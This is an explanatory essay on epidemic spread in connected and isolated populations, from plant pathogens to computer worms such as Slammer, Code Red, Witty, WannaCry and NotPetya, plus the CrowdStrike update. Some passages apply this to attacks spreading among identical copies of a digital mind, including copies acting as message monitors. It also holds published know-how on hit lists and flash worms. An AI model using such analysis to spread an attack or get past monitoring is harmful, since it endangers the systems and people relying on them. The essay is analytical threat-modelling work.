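|---|---|---|
| Well connected, healthy 2001–2014 | 6.4 | 62% |
| Well connected, infected in several years | 5.3 | 39% |
| Isolated, infected in several years | 4.5 | 28% |
| Isolated, healthy 2001–2014 | 2.5 | 10% |

The isolated populations were less resistant than the connected ones, and their resistance was less varied. Those that had escaped infection were the most vulnerable to it.

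Höckerstedt and colleagues attribute the difference to the movement of genes. Plantain seeds fall close to the mother plant, but wind carries pollen between populations. A well-connected population therefore receives a steady supply of resistance genes from many others, whether or not it has recently had mildew. An isolated population receives few new genes, so its resistance rises mainly when mildew kills susceptible plants and leaves the resistant ones to reproduce.

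Earlier analysis of the same survey found that mildew was less likely to colonise well-connected populations and less likely to persist in them, the opposite of what standard metapopulation theory predicts. Higher resistance in those populations would explain this.

The field evidence is limited because nobody assigned the plants to isolated or connected sites, and the figures for isolated, healthy populations come from only four populations. The researchers also built a simulation, which reproduced the pattern of resistance most often when each additional resistance gene harmed the plant less than the one before. But well-connected populations in the simulation had more disease on average, so it doesn't explain why mildew was less common in well-connected populations in Åland.

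More contact can leave hosts worse off. *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites* reports an experiment in which bacteria and a virus evolved together while both moved between populations. A little migration increased both the bacteria's resistance and the virus's ability to infect them. Further migration reduced the resistance but not the infectivity, so migration helped the virus more than the bacteria overall.

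### Wild flax and rust in Australia

A study of Australian wild flax seems at first to support the opposite conclusion from the one in Åland. In *Population Processes at Multiple Spatial Scales Maintain Diversity and Adaptation*, Nemri, Barrett and colleagues (2012) compared five flax populations in the mountains of New South Wales, no more than 20 kilometres apart, with five on the drier plains, up to 250 kilometres apart. They tested about 30 plants from each population against 12 samples of a rust fungus and grouped plants that resisted the same samples. The more widely separated plains populations had more variety, with 57 resistance types compared with 26 in the mountains.

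Besides distance, the regions differ in how their flax and rust reproduce. Where the researchers measured crossing, flax on the plains crossed with other plants 24% to 29% of the time, compared with only 2% to 3% in the mountains, where it otherwise fertilised itself. Crossing creates new combinations of resistance genes. The rust on the plains also reproduces sexually, while the mountain rust is almost entirely clonal. The study therefore can't show how much of the extra variety comes from distance.

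The two studies also measured variety at different scales. Höckerstedt and colleagues counted the resistance profiles within each plantain population, while the 57 and 26 types of flax are totals for whole regions. Single flax populations averaged 13.4 types on the plains and 8.4 in the mountains, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few populations. The plains had a higher total mainly because their populations shared fewer types. This is compatible with the results from Åland, since separation can make populations differ from each other even when some of them contain very little variety.

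Two flax populations on the plains were at opposite extremes of resistance diversity. At Gundagai, 30 plants had 27 resistance types among them. At Larras Lee, almost every plant was susceptible to every rust sample, so the variety of resistance elsewhere in the region would not have protected it. The rust at Larras Lee was still highly varied, with 23 types among 31 samples, even though it had almost no resistance to overcome.

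The layout of plants inside a population also differed. In the mountains, flax plants with similar resistance grew in clumps several metres across, while on the plains any clumps were less than two metres across. Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, show why this matters. Suppose that a share *f* of hosts resists a pathogen completely, and that the pathogen has not yet evolved a way round the resistance. In a share *φ* of attempts it lands on the same type of host that it came from, and otherwise it lands at random. The number of new infections per case is then

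*R* = R0 × [*φ* + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *f*)].

At an R0 of 2.5 and with no clumping (*φ* = 0), an outbreak cannot sustain itself once 60% of hosts are resistant. If *φ* is 0.2, the required share rises to 75%. If *φ* is 0.4 or more, every host must be resistant, because infected hosts otherwise have enough susceptible neighbours to keep the outbreak going. In the model, spreading resistance across several types makes it harder for the pathogen to evolve to overcome them all, but clumping weakens this protection too. Chabas and colleagues confirmed the benefit of varied resistance in experiments with bacteria and viruses.

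### Identical copies have no differences to preserve

In each of these cases, separation acted on differences that already existed or arose locally. The three bacterial strains differed before the experiment began. Papaïx and colleagues started with two types of plant, and the pathogen strains arose by mutation. The isolated plantains that had lived with mildew became more resistant because some of their ancestors already carried resistance genes.

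Much depends on that starting variety. Suppose 1% of a population is resistant, each outbreak kills 90% of the rest, and the survivors reproduce equally well. The resistant share rises to about 9% after one outbreak and about 50% after a second. If nobody is resistant at the start, the share stays at zero after any number of outbreaks, and the survivors live only by chance.

Exact copies of a digital mind would be in this second position. The formula from Chabas and colleagues gives the same result. When *f* is zero, the bracket equals 1 for any value of *φ*, so the arrangement of hosts by type has no effect, because there is only one type.

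Plants and bacteria can produce new variety through mutation and sex, although even in microbes this may be slow. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* followed a bacterial virus for 40 weeks in closed containers of compost microbes and detected no genetic change in the virus, despite massive outbreaks. Letting microbes move between containers created new variety, as virus genotypes combined and new mutations accumulated. The new forms then spread from container to container and replaced the old ones, which made the containers more alike.

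A stored template doesn't mutate when someone copies it, and a copy that runs alone for a year still has the flaws it started with. Its memories will have changed, but this could make it either easier or harder to deceive. The changes also wouldn't fix a flaw in the software that all the copies run on.

Isolation still delays an attack on identical copies. If a billion copies live in 1,000 separate groups, and each infected group infects one new group a month, the attack needs about ten months to reach them all. In a well-connected network, it might take minutes. The copies in the last group would be as easy to infect as those in the first, unless somebody had used the delay to find and repair the flaw.

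## How fast a worm spreads when every machine can reach every other

Computer worms have already spread through a population with very little spatial structure. On the internet of the early 2000s, a machine could often send data to any other machine whose address it had. Each address was one of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) numbers, so a worm could look for victims by guessing addresses. Researchers call this random scanning, and each guess a scan.

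A worm that guesses addresses at random is as likely to reach a machine on another continent as one in the next building. Distance adds only the time data takes to travel. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) puts the average one-way trip across the internet at 103 milliseconds, far less time than the fastest known worm needed to double the number of machines it had infected.

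### From scans to a doubling time

In 2002, Staniford and colleagues derived a logistic equation for a worm of this kind, d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*), which they call the random constant spread model. *K* is the initial rate at which an infected machine finds victims, and the model assumes it is the same for every machine, whatever its processor or connection. The model also assumes that an infected machine stays infected and that infecting it again doesn't make it scan faster.

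*K* depends on how fast the worm scans and how common its targets are. If *N* of the 2³² addresses belong to vulnerable machines, a scan finds one with probability *N*/2³². A machine that sends *r* scans a second therefore finds

*K* = *rN*/2³²

victims a second while nearly all of them are still uninfected. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, point out that *r* and *N* are interchangeable here. A worm with half as many targets spreads just as fast if it scans twice as quickly.

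The worm known as SQL Slammer, or Sapphire, is the standard test of the formula. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that Microsoft had already patched. It carried no code to damage its victims, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that an infected machine sent about 4,000 scans a second early in the outbreak, and they counted about 75,000 infected machines. These figures give

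*K* = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.07 per second.

Only one scan in about 57,000 hit a vulnerable machine, but at 4,000 scans a second, an infected machine found a victim about every 14 seconds. Each victim started scanning at once, so the number of infected machines doubled about every ten seconds (ln 2/*K*).

The published measurement of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, is probably not a doubling time, although it looks like a close match. Moore and colleagues also report that an infected machine could find about seven victims a minute at the start, and a *K* of seven a minute gives a doubling time of about six seconds. The published figure is almost exactly 1/*K*, the time in which the number of infected machines grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, by four of the same six researchers, calls it a "time constant", which supports this reading.

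If Slammer's true doubling time was six seconds, the formula's estimate was too long by a factor of 1.7. Part of the error may come from the number of targets, because 75,000 is a minimum. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) puts the total between 75,000 and 100,000, and using the higher number would reduce the formula's doubling time to 7.4 seconds.

### How researchers measured Slammer

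Nobody could watch the infected machines directly, so Moore and colleagues monitored blocks of addresses for unusual traffic, a method known as a network telescope. The best blocks contain no machines, because almost any traffic sent there is hostile or a mistake. If a worm spreads its scans evenly across all addresses, a telescope that covers a thousandth of them receives about a thousandth of the scans.

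*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the telescopes for Slammer effectively covered only 1/2¹⁴ of the internet, or one address in about 16,000. The best record of the first minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet of data it received. Its data collection failed temporarily about two minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, shortly before the worm reached its peak.

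That peak came after about three minutes, when Slammer was sending more than 55 million scans a second across the internet. The scan rate is more reliable than the count of infected machines because of mistakes in the worm's random number generator. Each infected machine cycled through only part of the address space, so some never scanned a monitored address. But the machines started from different points, and together they covered the internet fairly evenly. In the first half hour the telescopes recorded scans from 74,856 addresses, but they missed an unknown number of others and couldn't show when each machine was infected.

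The best-known claim about Slammer, that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, is an estimate based on its scan rate. Moore and colleagues calculate that 55 million scans a second would cover over 90% of the internet in a little more than ten minutes. This seems cautious, because at that rate the worm sent as many scans every 78 seconds as there are internet addresses, and evenly random scans would have covered 90% of addresses in about three minutes.

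Slammer infected machines all over the world within half an hour, rather than advancing along a front as the Black Death did. Of the infected machines, 43% were in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China. Code Red, a worm that spread by random scanning through different software in 2001, had a very similar distribution, with 44%, 11% and 5% in the same countries. This suggests that the location of vulnerable machines mattered much more than where either worm started. Moore and Shannon (2001) concluded in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that physical and geographical boundaries are "meaningless" against such an attack.

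### Why Code Red took hours

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS. Its first version, which appeared on 12 July 2001, started its random number generator from the same fixed values on every machine. All infected machines therefore tried the same addresses in the same order, and most attempts went to machines the worm had already tried. According to Staniford and colleagues' 2002 paper, this version spread linearly and never took over many machines.

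On 19 July a second version appeared, nearly identical to the first except that each machine started from its own random value. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*). Both versions ran on the same network and exploited the same flaw. To spread exponentially, the worm needed infected machines to search in different places, as well as a network that let them reach every other machine.

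Even the second version of Code Red had a published doubling time of 37 minutes, about 260 times Slammer's 8.5 seconds. Code Red had to open a connection to each target before attacking it, which meant sending a request and waiting for a reply. If no reply came, it waited until the attempt timed out. An infected machine ran 99 searches in parallel but made only about 11 attempts a second, so each search spent an average of nine seconds per address.

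Slammer's attack fitted into one packet of 404 bytes and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest machine the researchers observed sent 26,000 a second. Latency (the time a machine waits for data to arrive) limited Code Red, while bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second) limited Slammer.

The table applies the formula to both worms and compares the result with the *K* that researchers fitted to each outbreak.

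| | Code Red (2001) | Slammer (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | about 360,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Scans per second from each infected machine | 11 | 4,000 |
| *K* from the formula | 3.3 per hour | 4.2 per minute |
| *K* fitted to the outbreak | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | about 7 per minute |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from the fitted *K* | 23 to 26 minutes | about 6 seconds |

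Code Red's 37 minutes also appears to be 1/*K*, for a *K* of 1.6 per hour. The formula's estimates are off by a factor of about two, too high for one worm and too low for the other, so it is accurate enough to tell a worm that takes minutes from one that takes most of a day, but not to predict a precise time.

The logistic curve fits Code Red fairly well. It is steepest when half the machines are infected, and the number of new infections per unit of time is *KN*/4 at that point. With 360,000 machines and a *K* of 1.6 per hour, this comes to 2,400 new infections a minute. Moore and colleagues measured a peak of just over 2,000 a minute, though a gap in their data began at about the same time.

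Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the number of vulnerable machines from the speed of an outbreak. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July and start again on 1 August. For the second outbreak, Staniford and colleagues fitted a *K* of only 0.7 per hour and inferred that more than half of the vulnerable machines had been repaired. But Moore and colleagues recorded about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, more than three quarters of the July total. The two results are hard to reconcile, so a change in *K* is at best a rough guide to how many machines people have repaired.

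### How Slammer got in its own way

Slammer peaked at 55 million scans a second, but its 75,000 infected machines would have sent 300 million if each had kept up the early rate of 4,000. Assuming that nearly all of those machines were infected by the peak, each averaged about 730 scans a second, less than a fifth of the early rate.

The random constant spread model fits the early data on the Slammer worm extremely well, up to a point where the scan rate abruptly levels off. The rate levelled off because the worm had filled the links it needed to spread. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a site's internet connection could usually carry much less than one infected machine could send, so a second infected machine sharing that connection added little to the worm's total output. Some network equipment also crashed under the load, and some networks shut down.

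Congestion may have delayed Slammer by a few minutes. In the model with a constant *K*, the worm spreads from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in about two to three minutes, depending on whether *K* comes from the fit or the formula. The worm still infected most of the machines despite congestion, because even 730 scans a second from each infected machine was enough to find nearly all the rest.

Congestion also affected Code Red. Zou, Gong and Towsley's *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* extends the standard model to include the trouble the worm's traffic caused some routers and the countermeasures users and internet providers took during the outbreak.

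Slammer spread too fast for countermeasures of this kind. Within an hour, many sites had begun to block the packets that carried it. Conditions for blocking were ideal, because the packets were easy to recognise and used a port, a numbered channel for one kind of traffic, that few important services needed. The filters relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues conclude that filtering did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. WannaCry, by contrast, was halted in 2017 before it had infected most of its potential victims.

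A worm that wasted less traffic would cause less congestion. More than 99.99% of Slammer's scans went to addresses with no vulnerable machine, and these scans made up most of the traffic that filled the links.

### Hit lists

A randomly scanning worm spends most of its time infecting its first few thousand machines. Staniford and colleagues fitted a *K* of 1.8 per hour to Code Red. At that rate, the model has the worm spreading from one machine to 10,000 in about five hours, and to half of the 360,000 vulnerable machines in only two more.

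In this early phase, a few lucky guesses can put a worm well ahead of the average. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but at least 80% in the fastest 5% of runs.

An attacker can remove most of a worm's slow start by preparing a list of probably vulnerable machines, called a hit list, before releasing the worm. Staniford and colleagues simulated the effect in 2002 with 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that made 100 scans a second from each infected machine took a little under an hour to infect nearly all of them. With a hit list of 10,000 addresses and a way to avoid repeated scans, it took roughly 15 minutes.

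In March 2004, a worm called Witty infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds, although only about 12,000 machines on the whole internet were vulnerable. Shannon and Moore calculated that the odds of one infected machine finding so many by chance were worse than one in 10⁶⁰⁷. They concluded that the attacker had used a hit list of vulnerable machines or had already broken into the first machines.

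Errata Security (2014), a computer security blog, gives a better explanation. Witty attacked security software, and some of its victims were devices that inspected all the traffic sent to large blocks of addresses. A device that monitors 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a random scan as a machine with one address. Witty therefore infected these devices within seconds but took much longer to infect ordinary machines.

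Witty's packets support this account. The worm padded them with leftover data from the infected machine's memory, and the machines it infected next passed on some of the same bytes, so the packets contain a partial record of which machines infected which. If the attacker had started with a hundred chosen machines, the packets should contain about a hundred variants of those bytes. Errata Security found only two, few enough that the attacker's first random scans could have hit the machines they came from by chance.

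The Witty worm first infected devices that watched for attacks. If some copies of a digital mind were assigned to read everyone else's messages, an attack that worked on any copy that read it would probably reach them early too.

Witty also showed that a small population isn't safe from a fast worm. It infected most of its 12,000 potential victims in about 45 minutes. The formula gives about 40 minutes to reach 90% of them, if we start from the 160 machines infected after half a minute and use the average scan rate at the outbreak's peak, 970 scans a second per machine.

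### Flash worms

A worm with a complete list of vulnerable machines would not need to scan for them. Staniford and colleagues call this a flash worm, and in 2002 they estimated that it could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds. In 2004, with better data, they wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time.

The 2004 paper simulates an attack on about a million machines. The first machine infects 9,260 others, and each of these infects 107 more, for a total of 1,000,080 in two generations. On average over 100 runs, the worm infected 95% of the machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds.

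The simulation rests on favourable assumptions for the attacker:

- The list of vulnerable machines is complete and correct.
- The first machine has an exceptionally fast connection, able to send 750 megabits of worm traffic a second.
- The 9,260 machines in the middle are as fast as the fastest 5% of those that Witty infected.
- Travel times follow the real distribution for February 2004, which the researchers took from over 182 million measurements between 22 monitoring stations and more than a million destinations.

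Sending the data takes less than half the time. With average values, the first machine needs about 80 milliseconds to send its packets and each machine in the middle needs about 40, while the two trips across the internet take 206. That adds up to roughly 330 milliseconds. The simulated worm is slower because some connections are much slower than average, and a few parts of the internet took several seconds to reach.

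Many internet services use a protocol called TCP, in which two machines must exchange messages to open a connection before they send any data. A flash worm using TCP took 1.3 seconds to infect 95% of machines and 3.3 seconds to infect 99%. The opening exchange delays a flash worm much less than it delayed Code Red, because nearly every machine on the flash worm's list replies, while Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies that never came.

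Congestion would hardly slow a flash worm either. The whole outbreak would take only about a million packets, whereas Slammer sent 55 million every second at its peak.

An outdated list would reduce the damage, because a machine that isn't vulnerable can't infect the 107 below it. If a fifth of the addresses on the list were wrong, about a fifth of the vulnerable machines would escape. If each machine infected only two others, so that the worm spread through many generations, even a few per cent of wrong addresses would spare a large share of the targets, because an early failure cuts off every machine below it.

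All these speeds come from simulations. Nobody has observed a flash worm, and the fastest worm in the record, Slammer, took minutes.

### Copies that know each other's addresses

Digital minds that worked together might be easier to find than Slammer's victims were. Suppose a thousand copies were scattered at random among 2³² addresses. If a worm guessed addresses at Slammer's early rate, the number of infected copies would double about every 12 minutes. If the copies kept a shared directory, an infected copy could look up its next victims, and almost every attempt would reach one. Even if each infected copy made only one attempt a second, the number of infected copies would double in about 0.7 seconds at first.

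A directory helps a worm even more on a network with more addresses. IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, so a worm that guessed at random would in practice never find a victim, but a directory would work as well as before.

Even without a full directory, each copy would probably keep a list of its own contacts. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* cites rough calculations by Hindocha and Chien for a worm that spreads through the contact lists of an instant messaging service. Depending on their assumptions about the lists and the delay per message, it would reach 500,000 machines in 6 to 157 seconds. By these estimates, a worm limited to contact lists could spread faster than Slammer, which could reach any machine but had to find vulnerable ones by trying random addresses.

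## Boundaries that slow worms, and updates that cross them

Slammer spread almost as if the internet had no structure, because every machine it infected accepted data from strangers, which most computers don't do. Companies usually put a firewall between their machines and the internet to discard incoming traffic that nobody inside requested. The machines in many homes and offices also share one public address, so an attack sent to that address normally reaches only the router.

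These barriers mostly block attacks from outside. Inside them, machines can often contact each other freely, so one infected laptop can attack all the rest. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a single local network as well mixed, meaning that each machine is equally likely to contact any other. It does not treat the internet this way, because a few hubs there have a great many links and most machines have few.

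### When an infection can persist on a network

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, worked out when an infection can last on a network with any pattern of links. In their model, an infected machine infects each of its neighbours with probability β in each short time step, and somebody cleans it with probability δ. A cleaned machine can catch the infection again. The infection persists if

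β/δ > 1/λ₁,

and dies out exponentially if β/δ is below this threshold. Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked machines and a 0 for every other pair.

In a small network, you can find λ₁ by hand by giving each machine a positive number so that its neighbours' numbers add up to a multiple of its own, with the same multiple for every machine. That multiple is λ₁. In a ring, every machine can have the number 1, and its two neighbours' numbers then add up to 2, so λ₁ is 2. In a star with one hub and nine outer machines, λ₁ is 3, because the hub can have a 3 and each outer machine a 1. The hub's neighbours then add up to 9, which is three times its own number, and each outer machine's only neighbour is the hub, whose number is three times its own.

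| Ten machines | Links | λ₁ | Infection persists if β/δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a ring | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| In a star, with one hub | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| All linked to each other | 45 | 9 | 0.11 |

The star has one link fewer than the ring, but its threshold is a third lower. An infected hub can infect nine machines, and any of them can reinfect the hub after somebody cleans it. An infection that starts at the hub has nine routes of two links, all of them out and back, while one that starts in the ring has only four. The star's threshold falls as it gains outer machines. A star with *d* outer machines has a λ₁ of √*d*, so with 10,000 of them an infection can persist at a β/δ of just over 0.01.

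Chakrabarti and colleagues also calculated λ₁ for several real networks. The table compares the resulting thresholds with those for networks in which every member has the same number of links, where λ₁ equals that number.

| Network | Members | Average links per member | λ₁ | Threshold | Threshold if links were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large networks that make up the internet | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75 | 0.013 | 0.18 |
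| Email at the energy company Enron | 33,696 | 21 | 118 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Email inside a research institution | 1,049 | 71 | 83 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Hubs lower the threshold about thirteenfold in the internet network but hardly at all in the research institution, where most people wrote to many others. The Enron figure probably exaggerates the effect. The data came from the mailboxes of 151 employees, who look like hubs partly because the data leave out the other addresses' mailboxes.

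Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the threshold by infecting every member of a network and running 100 simulations of 10,000 time steps each. The infection died out below the threshold and survived above it. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to many other models of infection, in all of which the network's effect depends only on λ₁.

But an infection above the threshold doesn't always become large. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* considers machines that become immune once they recover. On a ring of such machines, an infection can only spread left and right, and it stops in each direction when it fails to infect the next machine. The expected outbreak is small no matter how many machines there are, even if β/δ is above 1/λ₁. A star no longer favors the infection either, because its hub can't be reinfected once it is immune.

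The threshold also doesn't show whether an infection can cross a boundary. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of two tightly linked groups joined by one bridge machine. Immunising the bridge would stop an outbreak in one group from reaching the other. It also reduces λ₁ more than immunising any other machine, but only from 6.80 to 6.77, because either group could sustain the infection by itself. To judge whether an infection would get from one company to the next, we need R*, the average number of new groups that an infected group infects.

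### WannaCry

The WannaCry worm, which appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It spread through a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing protocol, using an attack program called EternalBlue that the US National Security Agency had developed by 2012. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw. WannaCry spread without any action by users. Each infected machine looked for others to infect on its local network and at random internet addresses.

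Before it encrypted or attacked anything, the worm tried to contact a web domain with a meaningless name, and it stopped if the domain answered. At first nobody owned the domain. According to the security company Kryptos Logic's account, *WannaCry*, its researcher MalwareTech registered the domain to collect data on the worm, without initially realising that it was a kill switch. From then on, new copies of the worm that could reach the domain shut themselves down. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm had infected about 230,000 machines by that point, after roughly seven hours.

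They also estimate that the number of infected machines was doubling every 1.2 hours, but don't show how they derived this. At that rate, infections would multiply by about 57 in seven hours, so WannaCry would have needed about 4,000 infected machines at the start to reach 230,000. Starting from one machine, it would have had to double every 24 minutes. Perhaps it started on many machines at once, or spread faster at first and then slowed.

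Chernikova and colleagues measured WannaCry in a laboratory, on 51 virtual machines, and note that they couldn't observe its spread between networks. Halstead and Righetti cite this work as evidence that the worm was spreading exponentially. WannaCry probably did spread exponentially on the internet, given how it searched for victims, but these measurements don't demonstrate it.

### How much of its potential WannaCry reached

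Several very different numbers describe the size of the outbreak:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 230,000 | Machines infected in roughly seven hours, before the kill switch |
| 727,000 | Internet addresses of probable victims that contacted the domain over about two weeks |
| 2–3 million | Machines the worm entered after the kill switch without encrypting them |
| 14–16 million | Infections and reinfections that the kill switch made harmless |
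| 400 million | Upper limit on vulnerable machines, if nobody had installed the patch |

The three middle rows come from Kryptos Logic, which controlled the domain and could see which addresses contacted it. The number of addresses can differ from the number of machines. Thousands of office computers can share one address, which makes the outbreak look smaller, and some internet providers keep giving the same machine new addresses, which makes it look larger. Some addresses contacted the domain tens of thousands of times a day.

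The 14 to 16 million is a count of events, and one machine can account for many of them. The worm contacted the domain each time it started, so an infected machine that rebooted twice a day produced two more contacts a day. An unpatched machine could also be reinfected repeatedly. Kryptos Logic tried to allow for reboots and for attackers flooding the domain with traffic to knock it offline, but its estimate of 2 to 3 million machines still depends heavily on assumptions.

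The number of vulnerable machines is even harder to estimate. Halstead and Righetti take their upper limit of 400 million from an estimate of the computers then running Windows 8 or older. WannaCry's 230,000 victims are less than 0.1% of that. But many owners had installed the patch in the two months since its release, and firewalls protected many of the remaining machines.

Not every machine with the flaw could be infected, either. When Kryptos Logic tested WannaCry on Windows XP, the machines crashed without becoming infected. A Windows 7 machine was infected only after several attempts, and the worm stopped trying an address after five.

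If the worm entered another 2 to 3 million machines after the kill switch, the machines it infected in the first seven hours were only about 7% to 10% of all those it entered in two weeks. They were probably an even smaller share of all vulnerable machines, because these counts leave out networks the worm never got into. The traffic to the domain is therefore good evidence that WannaCry had not reached most of the vulnerable machines before the kill switch.

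Halstead and Righetti calculate that if WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, it would have infected 400 million unpatched machines in only 13 more hours. In the logistic model, which accounts for the worm running out of machines to infect, it would reach half of them after 13 hours and 90% after about 17. They think the projection is too high, because defenders would have disconnected and patched machines in that time. They compare it with scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm that enters companies by email encrypts tens of millions of computers; a worm that needs no email might spread further.

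A boundary can delay a worm but does little to stop it once it is inside, as one organisation in Kryptos Logic's data shows. The organisation had no infections in the first three days of the outbreak, then a single one on 18 May. By 25 May its machines had contacted the domain almost 150,000 times, from which Kryptos Logic inferred that at least 15,000 of them were infected.

Some boundaries helped the attackers. Where a firewall or internet provider blocked the kill-switch domain, the worm could not make the connection that would have stopped it, so it kept encrypting files and spreading.

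### WannaCry on a local network

In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released WannaCry on one of 50 virtual Windows 7 machines connected through a single switch. They repeated the experiment ten times. The worm took about 14 minutes on average to infect all 50 machines, so the number infected doubled every two and a half minutes on average. The estimated doubling time on the internet is 1.2 hours, almost 30 times as long.

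Firewalls explain only part of the difference. On the local network, the worm tried about 250 addresses in order, and one in five belonged to a vulnerable machine. On the internet, it picked at random from billions of addresses, most of which had no machine to infect.

The infection curve in the laboratory was not exponential, possibly because there were only 50 machines. New infections sped up for the first 700 seconds as more machines joined the attack, to as many as 16 in 100 seconds, and then slowed as uninfected machines ran out. Infected machines also interfered with each other. Late in the outbreak, more than 18 on average were attacking the same victim, and some victims crashed and had to restart before the worm could infect them.

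A defender on such a network would have to act very quickly, because nearly 20% of the infections came from machines that had been infected less than 50 seconds earlier.

Chernikova and colleagues ran 15 versions of WannaCry that searched for victims at different speeds, and found much less spread. In each run the worm contacted 34 to 37 machines and infected only 5 to 10 of them. The researchers suggest that some machines may have been immune. But they counted a machine as infected only once it began attacking others, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this can miss infected machines that never attack. Nguyen and colleagues instead checked each machine for the running worm, so the two experiments may disagree less than they appear to.

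Chernikova and colleagues also found that infected machines paused for irregular periods between attacks, so they added a dormant state to the usual model. In their model, the dormant state doesn't change R0, which is still β/μ, where β is the infection rate and μ the recovery rate. Pauses give defenders more time but don't make the outbreak more likely to die out, unless somebody finds and cleans the dormant machines.

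### NotPetya came in through accounting software

On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, Russian attackers released NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and sent the worm to its customers as a software update. Firewalls gave little protection because the customers' own machines had started the download.

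Once inside an organisation, NotPetya used EternalBlue and a related program, EternalRomance, to spread to machines without Microsoft's patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to other machines that accepted them, including patched ones.

NotPetya often infected most of an organisation's computers. Halstead and Righetti cite reports of 90% at a Ukrainian bank and 70% at the post office, where staff tried to shut machines down in time. But unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not search the wider internet for targets, so it mostly stayed within organisations that used M.E.Doc.

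The worm still spread far beyond Ukraine, because company networks cross national borders. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and the worm spread from there to Maersk's offices around the world. It came close to destroying all of the company's data. One essential backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine that held it offline.

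Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines worldwide. They base this on an anonymous security expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine and one company's finding that Ukraine had 75% of all cases. Both the expert's estimate and the total are hard to check. Halstead and Righetti also think the attackers could have caused far more damage with a small change that let NotPetya use EternalBlue to spread between networks, as WannaCry did.

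In Nguyen and colleagues' laboratory, NotPetya took about 24 minutes to infect all 50 machines, ten minutes longer than WannaCry. It didn't spread for the first 20 minutes, because the first infected machine spent about three seconds checking each address in the network and then waited another five minutes. That machine then infected a new one every five seconds, and finished before any of the others had completed their own search. Every infection came from the first machine, so the number of infected machines rose at a constant rate.

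The password attacks failed in this experiment, which may be why the spread was so orderly. An attack could spread very differently in a real company, where one administrator's password can open hundreds of machines. But the result shows that an attack doesn't need exponential growth to overrun a small group quickly if one machine can reach all the others.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

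An update can reach millions of machines without a worm. The security company CrowdStrike makes software that watches for attacks from deep inside the operating system, and it regularly sends customers small files that describe new threats. On 19 July 2024, one of these files contained an accidental error that made Windows crash.

CrowdStrike says it released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of those in use. Some were at airlines, banks and hospitals. The file crashed about 37 times as many machines as WannaCry infected before its kill switch was activated, in less than a fifth of the time.

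Each of these machines downloaded the faulty file directly from CrowdStrike, through a connection that its owners trusted and its firewall allowed. No machine passed the fault to another, so R0 between machines was zero, and an epidemiologist who looked only at contacts between them would have predicted no outbreak.

A faulty update also has no slow start, because it doesn't have to spread from a single machine by repeated doubling. If every machine checks for updates once an hour, at scattered times, half of them have the file after 30 minutes and all of them after an hour, whether there are a thousand or a billion. The main limit is how much data the company's servers can send.

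Repair took much longer. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the others kept crashing at startup before they could fetch a correction, so staff had to go to them and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the error. The company had sent the file to all its customers at once and has since begun to release such files in stages.

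M.E.Doc's update carried NotPetya past the firewalls of thousands of firms, and the worm then spread from machine to machine inside them, but CrowdStrike's file damaged only the machines that downloaded it. An attacker who gained control of a channel like CrowdStrike's could probably do much worse than either, because software with such deep access can steal or destroy a machine's data as well as crash the machine.

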